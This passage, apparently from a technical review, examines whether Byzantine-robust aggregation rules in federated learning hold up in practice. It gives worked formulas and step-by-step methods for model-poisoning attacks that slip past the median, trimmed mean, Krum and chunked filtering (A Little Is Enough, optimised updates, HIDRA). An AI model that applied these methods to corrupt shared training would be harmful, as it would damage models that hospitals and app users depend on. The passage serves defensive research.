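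The thousandfold gap between weak and strong bounds also appears only with a very large cohort. Ninety updates can vary around their average in at most 89 directions, so the direction with the most variance has at least 1/89 of the total. A strong rule's advantage, measured against the updates the server actually receives, is therefore less than a factor of ten, though the ten attackers in the example would still stand out.

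Finding the direction of greatest variance is slow for large models, so implementations take a shortcut. Choudhary and colleagues attack that shortcut, and *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes a faster method.

### What the convergence theorems conclude

A bound on κ covers one round. Convergence theorems turn it into a statement about the model at the end of training. In the version by Allouah and colleagues, each honest client sends the gradient of its loss over all its data, and the server aggregates the gradients with an (f, κ)-robust rule. After T rounds, the model that the server returns satisfies

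‖∇ℓ(ŵ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(ℓ(w₀) − ℓ*) / T

Here ℓ is the average loss of the honest clients, ŵ is the returned model, w₀ is the starting model and ℓ* is the lowest possible loss. G² bounds the variance of the honest clients' gradients, and L bounds how fast a gradient can change as the parameters change. The left side is the squared length of the gradient of ℓ, which is 0 wherever ℓ is flat.

The last term shrinks as training goes on, but 4κG² does not. If honest clients all have the same data, G is 0 and the attackers can't cause any lasting error, provided the server uses full gradients. Otherwise some error remains, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G².

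In the film model, the best value for the predicted score, w, is the honest users' average score. Each client's gradient is twice the difference between w and its own average, so if honest clients' averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, G² is 4. With 100 clients, ten attackers and the trimmed mean, 4κG² is 13.5. After enough rounds, the gradient's size is at most about 3.67, which puts w within 1.84 points of the honest average on a scale from 0 to 10.

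The film model's loss is flat only at the optimum. A neural network's loss can also be flat elsewhere, so for neural networks the theorem guarantees only a nearly flat point. Chen and colleagues add the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which a small gradient implies a loss close to its minimum. They also cover clients that take several training steps before reporting, as in federated averaging.

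Clients normally estimate their gradients from small random batches of data, and the resulting noise helps attackers hide. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) have each client send a running average of its gradients instead. The honest clients' averages move closer together as training proceeds, which makes it harder for attackers to hide. They proved that training approaches a flat point for any f below n/2, if the honest clients' data come from the same distribution. Allouah and colleagues extended the result to clients with different data, with a lasting error of at most 36κG². Both results hold on average over the random batches, so a single training run can turn out worse.

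All these convergence theorems are about the average loss on honest clients' data, so they don't guarantee the model's output on any particular input. If no honest client has photographed hemlock beside a blue coin, such photographs don't enter that average. Ordinary hemlock photographs do, but they barely affect it if they are rare. The theorems also don't establish how accurate the model will be, so neither part of the plant company's top claim follows from them.

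### The premises

The theorems differ in detail, but together they rely on the following premises:

- In every round, at most f of the n updates come from Byzantine clients, and f is less than n/2. Krum in its original form needs n ≥ 2f + 3. As *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out, the limit applies to the clients that take part in each round and not only to the whole population.
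- The server's setting for f is at least the true number of attackers.
- The variance of honest clients' gradients is at most G², whatever the model's current parameters. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let this variance grow with the gradient, which covers more learning problems, but they show that training then breaks down when the attackers' share is still below half.
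- Each honest client's loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and the average loss has a lowest value.
- Honest clients follow the algorithm. They send exact gradients, or estimates that are right on average and have limited variance.
- The honest clients and their data stay the same throughout training. Clients that send running averages also have to remember them from one round to the next.
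- The server is trustworthy. It sees each update separately, gives all clients equal weight and runs the rule that the proof covers.
- The server uses the step size in the theorem and returns the right model. In the full-gradient theorem, this is the model from the round with the smallest aggregate, which may not be the latest one.
- For iterative filtering, the server knows in advance roughly how large the variance of honest updates can be.
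- For Blanchard and colleagues' original Krum theorem, all honest updates come from the same distribution, and the true gradient is long compared with the noise in one client's update. With ten attackers in 100, it has to be about 21 times as long. The gradient shrinks as training approaches an optimum, so this premise eventually fails unless the noise shrinks too.

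## Whether the statistical premises hold and can be checked

Three of these premises concern things the server does not know: how many clients are Byzantine, how noisy the honest updates are, and how much honest clients' data differ. Researchers have tested each premise, mostly on public datasets divided among simulated clients.

### The assumed number of attackers

Krum, the trimmed mean and mixing all need an assumed number of attackers, f̂, which determines how many updates the server drops or averages. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when f̂ differs from the true number, f.

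If f̂, the assumed number of attackers, is below the true number f, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose f̂ is 4 and five attackers each send a value of one billion for the same parameter. The trimmed mean drops four of those values and includes the fifth in the average. Chen and colleagues proved that for any f̂ below f, f attackers can make training diverge for at least one rule that tolerates f̂ attackers and one well-behaved learning problem.

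If f̂ is too high, the server discards information from honest clients. As in the proof of the minimum κ, a rule that tolerates two attackers in ten has to return 0 when eight clients send 0 and two send 1. If all ten are honest phones and only those two have photographed hemlock, the right answer is the mean, 0.2, but the app learns nothing from the two.

If a rule tolerates f̂ attackers and only f are present, its κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). The table gives this minimum for a cohort of 100 with five attackers. The last column shows how far from the best score the film model can end up with this κ, if honest users' average scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and their ratings follow the least favourable pattern.

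| Setting f̂ | Minimum κ, f̂/(95 − f̂) | Lasting error in the film model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.24 points |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.34 points |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.52 points |
| 49 | 1.065 | 1.03 points |

In the proof of this result, the attackers behave exactly like honest clients, so the error comes entirely from the server's precautions against attack. The true error could be higher than the minimum, since the upper bound for the best rule that Chen and colleagues analysed is 84 times as high.

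The last row is for the coordinate-wise median. It has no setting for f, so the server can't set it too low, but it tolerates up to 49 attackers in 100 and therefore has the highest minimum in the table. The plant company needs f̂ to be about 19 to cover unlucky cohorts, which would roughly double the worst-case error compared with a setting of 5.

Chen and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. They varied f̂ and how much the clients' data differed. In the runs with attackers, four clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 10%.

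| Setting f̂ | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

When clients have similar data, the server should overestimate the number of attackers, because setting it to 7 loses about two points, while setting it one below the true number loses about 50. When clients have very different data, guarding against seven attackers when there are none loses 22 points. These results cover only one rule and one crude attack.

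Counting clients is also the wrong measure if some have more weight than others. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) state the majority condition in terms of data: attackers must hold less than half of the training examples, unless the server has clean data or prior statistics. The film-app attacker who claimed 9,100 examples was one client in ten but had 91% of the weight.

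### Noise in honest updates

If the noise from small random batches is much larger than the true gradient, honest updates point in almost random directions and a few coordinated attackers can decide the aggregate. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, compare this to a vote in which the honest majority can't agree.

They measured the problem for a rule called minimum-diameter averaging. The server considers every group of n − f updates, finds the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages that group. The rule's proof assumes that

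(typical length of the noise) / (length of the true gradient) < (n − f) / (2f)

With 20 clients, the limit on the ratio is 9.5 for one attacker, 1.5 for five and 0.75 for eight. With five attackers among 18 clients, Multi-Krum's original proof requires a ratio of at most about 0.08, whereas minimum-diameter averaging allows up to 1.3. Noise usually shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so meeting the lower limit would take batches roughly 250 times as large.

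El Mhamdi and colleagues estimated the ratio over the first 100 steps of training, for batches of up to 256 examples. Multi-Krum's condition failed even at 256. The condition for minimum-diameter averaging held for one attacker at a batch size of 32, but failed for five attackers at every size they tried.

A failed condition only means that the proof no longer applies, but in their experiments accuracy fell too. When eight of the 20 clients were attackers and each shifted every parameter slightly, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 67% without an attack. The attack had a clear effect only when attackers made up more than about 20% of the clients, and larger batches reduced the damage.

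The first 100 steps are probably a favourable time to measure, because gradients tend to shrink as training goes on but the noise may not. Many phones also have too little data for batches of 256, since a plant-app user may have corrected only 20 photographs.

Newer proofs based on κ have the same problem. If the trimmed mean has a κ of 0.84 and the noise in the honest updates has twice the norm of their average, the bias can have 1.8 times the norm of that average, so the aggregate could point in the opposite direction.

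Clients can reduce the noise by sending a running average of their gradients, the approach that Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed. In each round a client computes

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

where gₜ is its new gradient and mₜ is what it sends. With β = 0.99, the noise eventually becomes about 14 times shorter, the same reduction as from a batch 199 times as large. But the running average also contains gradients computed on older versions of the model. Increasing β brings honest clients closer to one another and can take them all further from the current gradient, so the proof needs a β that balances the two effects.

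Farhadkhani and colleagues tested four attacks, with five attackers among 15 clients on handwritten digits and five among 25 on CIFAR-10. With β = 0.99, models trained using the rules that met their robustness definition were about as accurate as models trained without attackers, but with β = 0, some of the attacks did serious damage.

This suits a federation of hospitals that take part in every round, but not the plant app, where each phone takes part about once in 1,000 days and has no recent gradients to average. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) keep a running average of the aggregates on the server, so the clients need no memory. This can speed up training, but the aggregation rule still receives the noisy updates, and they acknowledge that their method is only as resilient as that rule.

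Xu and colleagues also warn that clients' running averages drift apart when their data differ. Averaging over time removes the random noise but leaves the differences between clients.

### Differences between clients' data

The premise that the variance of honest clients' gradients never exceeds a constant G² fails even for simple models. Suppose client A has the loss θ²/2 and client B has a loss that doesn't depend on θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any constant when θ is large enough.

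In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues replace that premise with a weaker assumption:

variance of honest gradients ≤ G² + B² ‖∇ℓ‖²

where ∇ℓ is the average honest gradient. For clients A and B, the average gradient is θ/2, so the inequality holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

"Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity" proves that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless the attackers' share of participants is below 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the differences between honest participants' gradients can grow with the size of their average gradient. This limit is one half when B is 0, one third when B is 1 and one sixth when B is 2.

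The share of malicious participants that training can tolerate may be lower than one half. Suppose ten hospitals train a model with one parameter, which sets how strongly a blood test counts as a sign of a rare disease. Four hospitals almost never see the disease, so their gradients are close to 0 whatever the parameter is. Three hospitals have data that fit a value of 0, and three have data that fit a value of 5. One of these two groups of three is malicious.

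If the group favouring 5 is honest, the best value for the honest hospitals is close to 5. If the other group is honest, it is close to 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses is at least about 2.5 away from the best value in one of them. The attackers could favour 500 instead of 5, so the error has no limit. Seven of the ten hospitals are honest, but four of those seven have almost no influence on this parameter.

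The limit of 1/(2 + B²) comes from the same example. Among the seven honest hospitals, three have some gradient g and four have 0, so the average is 3g/7 and the variance is 12g²/49. Dividing the variance by the squared average gives B² = 4/3, so 1/(2 + B²) is 0.3, which is the attackers' share. With n clients and f attackers, the same calculation gives B² = (n − 2f)/f, which rearranges to f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

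Below the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With ten attackers among 100 clients, the factor multiplying G² is 0.125 when B² is 0, 0.25 when B² is 4 and 1 when B² is 7. When B² reaches 8, there is no bound.

Allouah and colleagues tested this on a simple digit recogniser with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit. They added between one and nine attackers, who reversed the direction of their updates. The researchers tried four rules, all with mixing, and under each one training failed to converge once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. Few real clients hold only one kind of example, so this setup is probably harsher than most federations. But hospitals can also differ in ways the experiment left out, such as their scanners and how their doctors record diagnoses.

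The proofs for practical rules need clients to be much more alike than the limit requires. Allouah and colleagues' convergence theorem under the weaker assumption requires κB² < 1. With ten attackers among 100 clients, their proven bounds on κ mean that B² must be below about 1.19 for the trimmed mean and 0.20 for the median, whereas the limit for any rule is 8. Some recent proofs don't use the weaker assumption; Zuo and colleagues, for example, still assume a constant bound.

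### Two hospitals that send the same updates

Suppose nine hospitals in a federation of ten send 0 for some parameter and the tenth sends 1. The tenth might be an honest specialist centre whose patients are different, or an attacker might control it and send exactly the updates such a centre would send, in every round.

The right average is 0.1 if the tenth hospital is honest and 0 if an attacker controls it. The server again receives identical inputs in both cases, so any aggregation rule, statistical test or anomaly detector that uses only the updates is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. A longer history of updates doesn't help, because the histories are identical too.

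The attacker can send any update that some plausible hospital could send, without knowing what a particular honest hospital would have sent. This limits the attacker to damage that a hospital with unusual but honest data could also cause. That damage can be larger when the federation accepts more variety.

The server cannot tell from updates alone how many attackers there are. An attacker who behaves honestly for a year still counts towards f, but nothing in that year's updates shows that the client is an attacker. The true gradient and the honest variance are uncertain for the same reason. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their theorem are hard to estimate because they depend on the true gradient's length, the clients' data and the attack. They suggest choosing the step size and momentum by experiment instead.

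The server can check whether all the updates in a round lie within a distance D of one another. If they do, the honest ones do too, however many attackers there are. If f of the n updates are malicious, the plain average is then at most (f/n) × D from the honest average. But one attacker can make this check useless by sending an outlier, because the server can't tell whether the outlier is honest. Passing in one round also doesn't show that the next round will pass.

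### Pilots, trusted samples and monitoring

The company can measure heterogeneity in a pilot with clients it knows to be honest. Suppose the plant company trains the app on 200 employees' phones. Early in training, the squared length of the average gradient is 25 and the variance across phones is 54. Later they are 1 and 6. Both pairs of measurements fit the heterogeneity bound with G² = 4 and B² = 2. If the other measurements also stay within that bound, the phones' B² is at most 2 for the models in the pilot.

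If B² is 2 for the whole fleet, no rule can guarantee a bounded error with 25 or more attackers in a cohort of 100. The convergence proof for the trimmed mean requires κ to be below 0.5, which the proven bound guarantees for up to six attackers. Even with only 5% of phones malicious, 23% of cohorts in the plant app's fleet would contain seven or more attackers, so the proof would not cover this deployment.

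A pilot can also give false reassurance. Employees may all live in one city and photograph similar plants, so their phones would differ from one another less than users' phones do. If 1% of users are unusual in some important way, a random sample of 200 phones has a 13% chance of missing all of them. The inequality has to hold for every model that training might reach, and an attacker could push the real model into a state the pilot never tested. New users and new seasons also change the data after the pilot ends.

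A trusted sample of photographs lets the server estimate the true gradient, including its length, and compare clients' updates with it. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that verified data can allow a server to tolerate a majority of attackers, which no rule can do from updates alone. But the server can misjudge updates that concern cases missing from the sample. If a federation's trusted records include no patients like those of the specialist centre, that centre's honest updates will look wrong. An attacker can also send updates that agree with the sample on the cases it covers and poison the model on others. Chen and colleagues note that a representative sample may resemble the clients' private data closely enough to raise privacy concerns.

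Monitoring the spread of updates takes less work and can reveal a sudden change in participants. An attacker can evade it by training honestly on ordinary data. Suppose six honest hospitals send 0 and one sends 1, a variance of 0.12. Three attackers who also send 0 reduce the variance to 0.09, so the federation looks healthier. They also reduce the unusual hospital's weight in the plain average from 1/7 to 1/10, and they can start sending malicious updates later.

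An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. If the operator responds by raising f̂, the model becomes less accurate. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues with four attackers and very different data, raising f̂ from 4 to 7 lowered accuracy by 10.9 percentage points.

The federation needs information from outside the updates to distinguish the two hospitals. For example, an independent doctor could inspect a sample of the specialist centre's records. The federation could also recruit other hospitals with similar patients, since Farhadkhani and colleagues point to a result that resilience needs some redundancy when clients' data differ. If at most f hospitals are malicious and f + 1 independently report the same pattern, at least one of them is honest. The federation needs 2f + 1 hospitals that treat such patients to ensure that most of those hospitals are honest. With three possible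 attackers, that means seven hospitals, which a federation of ten is unlikely to have for a rare disease.

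## Attacks that degrade accuracy despite robust aggregation

A bias bound limits how far an attacker can push the aggregate, but an attacker can push it that far in every round. Since 2019, researchers have used this to build untargeted attacks that badly damage models trained with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or iterative filtering. The attacks succeeded without disproving any theorem, either because a premise was false, because the bound allowed more bias than the model could withstand, or, in one case, because the server was running a modified version of the algorithm in the proof.

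### Hiding inside honest noise

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a small shift in every parameter can degrade accuracy, whereas early defences assumed that an attacker has to send updates far from the honest ones. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest clients' values. All the malicious clients then send μ + zσ, where z is the size of the shift in standard deviations. If their data resemble the other clients' data, they can estimate μ and σ from the updates they would have sent honestly, without seeing anyone else's.

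Baruch and colleagues choose z so that the attacker controls the median. With n clients, of which m are malicious, the attacker needs a majority, so it needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

honest clients whose values happen to lie even farther out than its own. The attacker then takes the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − s) / n

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

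Their example has 24 malicious clients out of 50. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs s = 2 honest clients. The fraction (50 − 2)/50 is 0.96, which corresponds to z = 1.75 in the standard normal distribution. If two honest values lie above μ + 1.75σ, they and the 24 malicious values make up the top 26, and the median is the attacker's value.

This calculation contains a slip. Only 26 of the 50 clients are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one client, so on average the attacker gets one of the two it needs. The fraction should cover honest clients only:

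Φ(z) < (n − m − s) / (n − m)

That gives 24/26 = 0.923 and z ≈ 1.43.

The formula apparently changed before publication. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, wrote the condition with the corrected fraction while asking for clearer notation. Two later papers on Byzantine attacks, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), also give the corrected version. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) repeated the test with 24 of 50 clients and put the permitted shift at about 1.5.

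| Malicious clients | Honest clients needed, s | z, 2019 preprint | z, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 12 of 51 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 5 of 100 | 46 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

With five malicious clients in 100, the attacker needs the updates of 46 of the 95 honest clients to be farther out than its own. It therefore has to keep its updates almost exactly at the mean, so controlling the median gains it almost nothing.

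An attacker can do damage without controlling the median. Baruch and colleagues ran their main experiments with about 12 malicious clients out of 51. Their formula gives a shift (z) of 0.60 for that case, but they used 1.5 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 1.0 on CIFAR10. *FedSECA* (2024), which tests the attack in a small federation, also found the formula's z ineffective and set it by hand to slightly more than 1.

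On CIFAR10, the paper's model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table shows the results when 20% of clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The paper gives accuracy losses as percentages of the original accuracy, and the last column converts them.

| Rule | Relative loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
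| Bulyan (Krum applied repeatedly, then a trimmed mean) | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations. Krum did worst because the attack exploits the distances Krum relies on. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 in each. Two honest updates are then typically about 1,414 apart. A malicious update with z = 0.5 is only about 1,118 from each honest update, closer than the honest updates are to one another. The malicious updates are also identical, so the distances between them are 0, and they get the best Krum scores.

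Baruch and colleagues' results suggest that Krum chose the attacker's update in nearly every round. When they shifted every client's update by one standard deviation and used no defence, accuracy was 20.9%, almost the same as with Krum and 20% malicious clients. Even with 5% malicious clients, two or three out of 51, accuracy with Krum fell by a third.

The experiment also shows that a premise of Krum's original theorem was false. With ten attackers among 51 clients, the theorem requires the true gradient to be about 20 times as long as the noise in one client's update. Shifting every parameter by one standard deviation adds an error as long as that noise, so it would have changed such a gradient by only 5%, and the model would still have learned.

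One NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether its main finding was a tautology, since it amounts to saying that defences fail outside their assumptions. The paper's contribution is to show that those assumptions fail under ordinary conditions. Its published abstract reports that the noise is large enough for the attack to work even on MNIST. The conference's summary of the reviews still asked for a clearer account of the setting, because some of the attacked rules may be robust in the setting they were designed for.

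Newer bounds based on κ don't assume that noise is small, but the attack still stays within them. Shifting every parameter by one standard deviation makes the squared bias equal to the variance of the honest updates, which corresponds to a κ of 1. By comparison, the proven upper bound for Krum is about 8 when ten of 51 participants are attackers.

The attack still works against these rules. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026), which studies federated models that attach error margins to their predictions, reports that the attack degrades Krum and Multi-Krum in particular.

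Inner-product manipulation, from *Fall of Empires* by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, is a simpler way to exploit noise. Malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) tests −0.1. If the honest average is short compared with the noise, this update is close to the centre of the honest ones and doesn't stand out. With plain averaging and 11 malicious clients out of 25, the model would still learn at about half speed, because the average would be 0.52 times the honest one. But if the server uses Krum and picks a malicious update, the model takes a small step backwards, and this can happen again in the next round.

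### Choosing the worst update for each rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang, Cao and colleagues treat the attack in each round as an optimisation problem. The attacker works out which way the model would move without an attack, then looks for malicious updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction. The best updates depend on the aggregation rule.

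Attackers can bias a trimmed mean even when the server discards every value they send. Suppose eight honest clients send −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for some parameter, which average 0.25, and two malicious clients send −1. The server drops the two smallest values, which are the malicious ones, and the two largest, which are honest. The remaining six average 0.083, a third of the honest average. Sending −1,000,000 would have the same effect, so this is the most that two attackers can do here. They can repeat the attack for every parameter, pushing down where the honest average is positive and up where it is negative.

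An attack by Fang and colleagues raised the error rate of a neural network trained on MNIST with the Krum aggregation rule from 11% to 75%. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half the clients. They consider both an attacker who sees only its own clients and one who sees every client's data and model, a case they describe as unlikely in practice and use to estimate the greatest possible damage. An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can design its updates for one rule and use them against another, which worked to varying degrees. Data poisoning had only limited success against the same rules.

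Fang and colleagues also tried two defences in which the server tests updates on a validation dataset. One removes the updates that most increase the error rate, and the other removes those that most increase the loss. The loss-based defence worked better, and was effective against updates designed for the trimmed mean but not against those designed for Krum.

They accept that the theorems still hold under their attack. Many of those theorems are asymptotic, so they give the order of the error without constant factors. If n is the number of training examples on each client, errors of 1/√n and 100/√n have the same order, but the models could differ enormously in accuracy.

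Bounds with explicit constants can also be too loose. In the example with ten clients, the variance of the honest values is 0.1425 and the trimmed mean's proven κ is 2.67, so the bias can be at most 0.62. The actual bias was 0.17. The honest average is only 0.25, so the theorem would still hold if the aggregate were −0.37, which would move the model in the wrong direction.

### Small shifts that add up over many rounds

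An attacker can push a parameter in the same direction every round, so the shifts accumulate, while the noise in honest updates varies in direction and largely cancels out. If ten of 100 clients shift a parameter up by one standard deviation every round, the attack moves a plain average by 0.1 per round. Honest noise moves it by about 0.095 up or down, so the attack doesn't stand out in a single round. Over 1,000 rounds, the malicious shifts add up to 100 and the noise to about 3. In practice, honest gradients pull the model back as it moves away from the optimum, and it settles where they balance the attack.

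Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this problem affects every rule that ignores past rounds. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all do. For any such rule, there is a learning problem on which the expected error stays at least of the order of

δσ² / μ

where δ is the attacker fraction, σ² is the variance of the noise in one client's gradient, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the loss is nearly flat, μ is small and the error can be very large. The result holds even when all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so it does not depend on heterogeneity.

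The proof requires the number of malicious clients, δn, to be at least 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that means at least 32 malicious clients. The theorem does not cover the experiments in the same paper, which had 25 clients in total, but they show the same weakness. Five malicious clients using the attack by Baruch and colleagues markedly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 under every robust rule that kept no history.

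To defend against this, Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its gradients, known as worker momentum. Averaging shrinks the noise in honest clients' gradients but not a malicious shift that is the same in every round. With a momentum coefficient of β = 0.99, a shift of one standard deviation of the original noise becomes about 14 standard deviations of the remaining noise. A shift that large is easy to detect, so the attacker has to reduce it.

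They combine momentum with a new rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's aggregate, and computes

new aggregate = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is client i's update. Any update farther than τ from v counts as though it were exactly τ away, so no client can move the aggregate by more than τ/n in one pass. In the film model, nine honest updates added up to 1.80 and an attacker sent −51.80, which moved the plain average to −5. With v = 0.20 and τ = 0.05, the server treats −51.80 as 0.15. The aggregate is 0.195, against 0.20 without the attack.

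Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and four types of attack. Momentum generally helped every aggregation rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and with momentum it nearly matched training without attackers, both under the attack by Baruch and colleagues and under inner-product manipulation with 11 malicious clients.

They also found that some older rules can fail even without an attacker. In one test, half of the digits belonged to one class, a quarter to another, and so on. The median and Krum treated updates from the rare classes as outliers, so the model learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

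The guarantee for centred clipping is much weaker than these results. The theorem covers attacker fractions up to 10% and has a constant of 4,000. At 10%, it allows a typical error of 20 times the distance between two honest updates, which is too loose to be useful. The paper says the constants could be improved and acknowledges a mistake in an earlier proof about the rule.

Momentum also works only if the same clients are malicious throughout training. If a different group can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, so none can converge to the optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which a federation of hospitals can do.

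An attacker can also adapt to centred clipping (*Byzantines can also Learn from History: Fall of Centered Clipping in Federated Learning*). The reference point, by default the last aggregate, is a likely target. A client that takes part in consecutive rounds sees how the model changed between them, and if it knows the server's step size, it can calculate that aggregate. It then knows where its update should lie to avoid clipping.

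### HIDRA and the cost of strong rules

Iterative filtering, which removes outliers along the direction where the updates vary most, should stop all these attacks, because its bound on the error attackers can introduce does not grow with the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues agree that earlier attacks have little effect on this method. Their own attack, HIDRA, exploits how the method is implemented in practice.

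The standard way to find the direction of greatest variance uses a covariance matrix with one row and column per parameter, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For 10,000 parameters, Choudhary and colleagues estimate about 150 seconds on one processor core. For a million parameters, the same method would take almost five years, and the server might have to repeat it several times per round. In practical versions, the server therefore splits each update into chunks of, for example, 1,000 parameters, filters each chunk separately, and joins the results.

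HIDRA attacks every chunk at once. Filtering stops when the greatest variance falls below a threshold, which must be higher than the variance of honest updates, commonly by a factor of √20 (about 4.5). The attacker places all its updates in one direction, as far out as the threshold allows. If the attacker controls 20% of the updates, they can sit about 4.5 standard deviations from the honest average, which moves the chunk's average by about 0.9 standard deviations.

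Within a single chunk, this bias is roughly what the theorem permits. But the CIFAR10 model has 1.7 million parameters, or 1,700 chunks, and the attacker gets the same bias in each. The combined bias is about 41 (√1,700) times as large as the bias in one chunk. In general, the bias grows with √(εd), where ε is the attacker fraction and d is the number of parameters. Strong aggregation rules were meant to prevent this growth.

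Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The honest clients' data came from the same distribution, so heterogeneity did not cause the damage. The table gives the accuracy loss, in percentage points, when the server filtered in chunks of 1,000.

| Dataset | Attacker sees every update | Attacker sees only its own clients' updates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 (from 94% to 7%) | 86 |
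| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR10 | 62 | 26 |

In several cases, HIDRA reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes. Earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points in the same setup. HIDRA also works with fewer malicious clients, reducing accuracy by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST when 5% of clients were malicious and by more than 20 points on CIFAR10 when 10% were.

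Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational problem is fundamental. They prove that, for certain sets of updates, any fast strong rule would also provide a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. They say the best known methods for finding it take time proportional to the smaller of d³ and n²d. For a cohort of 100 (n) and a million parameters (d), n²d is ten billion operations, which takes one processor core a few seconds. The server can compute the inner product of every pair of updates and find the direction from the resulting 100 × 100 table, so small cohorts don't need chunks.

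Removing the chunks may not help much, however, because strong rules lose most of their advantage in a cohort this small. If the noise is similar in every parameter, a filter on whole updates has to allow about as much bias as the filter on chunks did.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* introduced a rule called RandEigen in 2025 in response to HIDRA. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the total size of the updates, so the server can filter them without splitting them into pieces. Unlike ordinary filtering, RandEigen doesn't require the server to know the variance of honest updates. In the paper's experiments, it neutralised ten poisoning attacks.

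The proof for RandEigen assumes that fewer than 1/12 of clients are malicious, or at most eight in a cohort of 100. The main HIDRA experiments use 20%, where only tests support RandEigen, and tests against known attacks don't show how well it would resist an attack designed specifically for it. In the plant app, where 5% of phones are malicious, nine or more malicious phones would enter the cohort in about 6% of rounds, and the proof would not cover those rounds.

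HIDRA is not hard to spot, since every malicious client sends the same vector. Choudhary and colleagues say that a specialised defence could detect it, and that they did not design it to be stealthy. But an operator can't count on attackers coordinating this way, because XFED, a 2026 attack, needs no collusion between malicious clients.

### What failed in each case

The accuracy figures come from different models and datasets, so they do not rank the attacks.

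| Case | Attackers and data | Accuracy | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of one standard deviation, against Krum | 20% of 51 clients, CIFAR10 | From 59.6% to about 20% | A premise was false. The noise was too large for Krum's original theorem. The newer κ bound held but was too loose. |
| The same shift, against the trimmed mean | 20% of 51 clients, CIFAR10 | From 59.6% to about 33% | The bound was too loose. |
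| Optimised updates, against Krum | Fewer than half of clients, MNIST | From 89% to 25% | The bound was too loose. It gave the order of the error and left out the constants. |
| The same shift in every round, against rules without memory | 5 of 25 clients, CIFAR-10 | Marked loss under every rule | The bound was too loose. It limited the bias in each round, and the biases accumulated. |
| HIDRA, against filtering in chunks | 20 of 100 clients, MNIST | From 94% to 7% | The code was not the algorithm in the proof. |
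| Earlier proof for centred clipping | No attack | Not applicable | The proof contained a mistake, which the published version corrects. |

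## Targeted and backdoor poisoning within the guaranteed bounds

An attacker who wants a plant-identification app to fail only on hemlock has to change the model much less than one who wants it to fail on most plants. A proven bound on bias may therefore stop the broader attack but not the targeted one, so the premise that bounded bias means bounded harm should be tested separately for targeted attacks.

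### How a harmful change fits inside the bound

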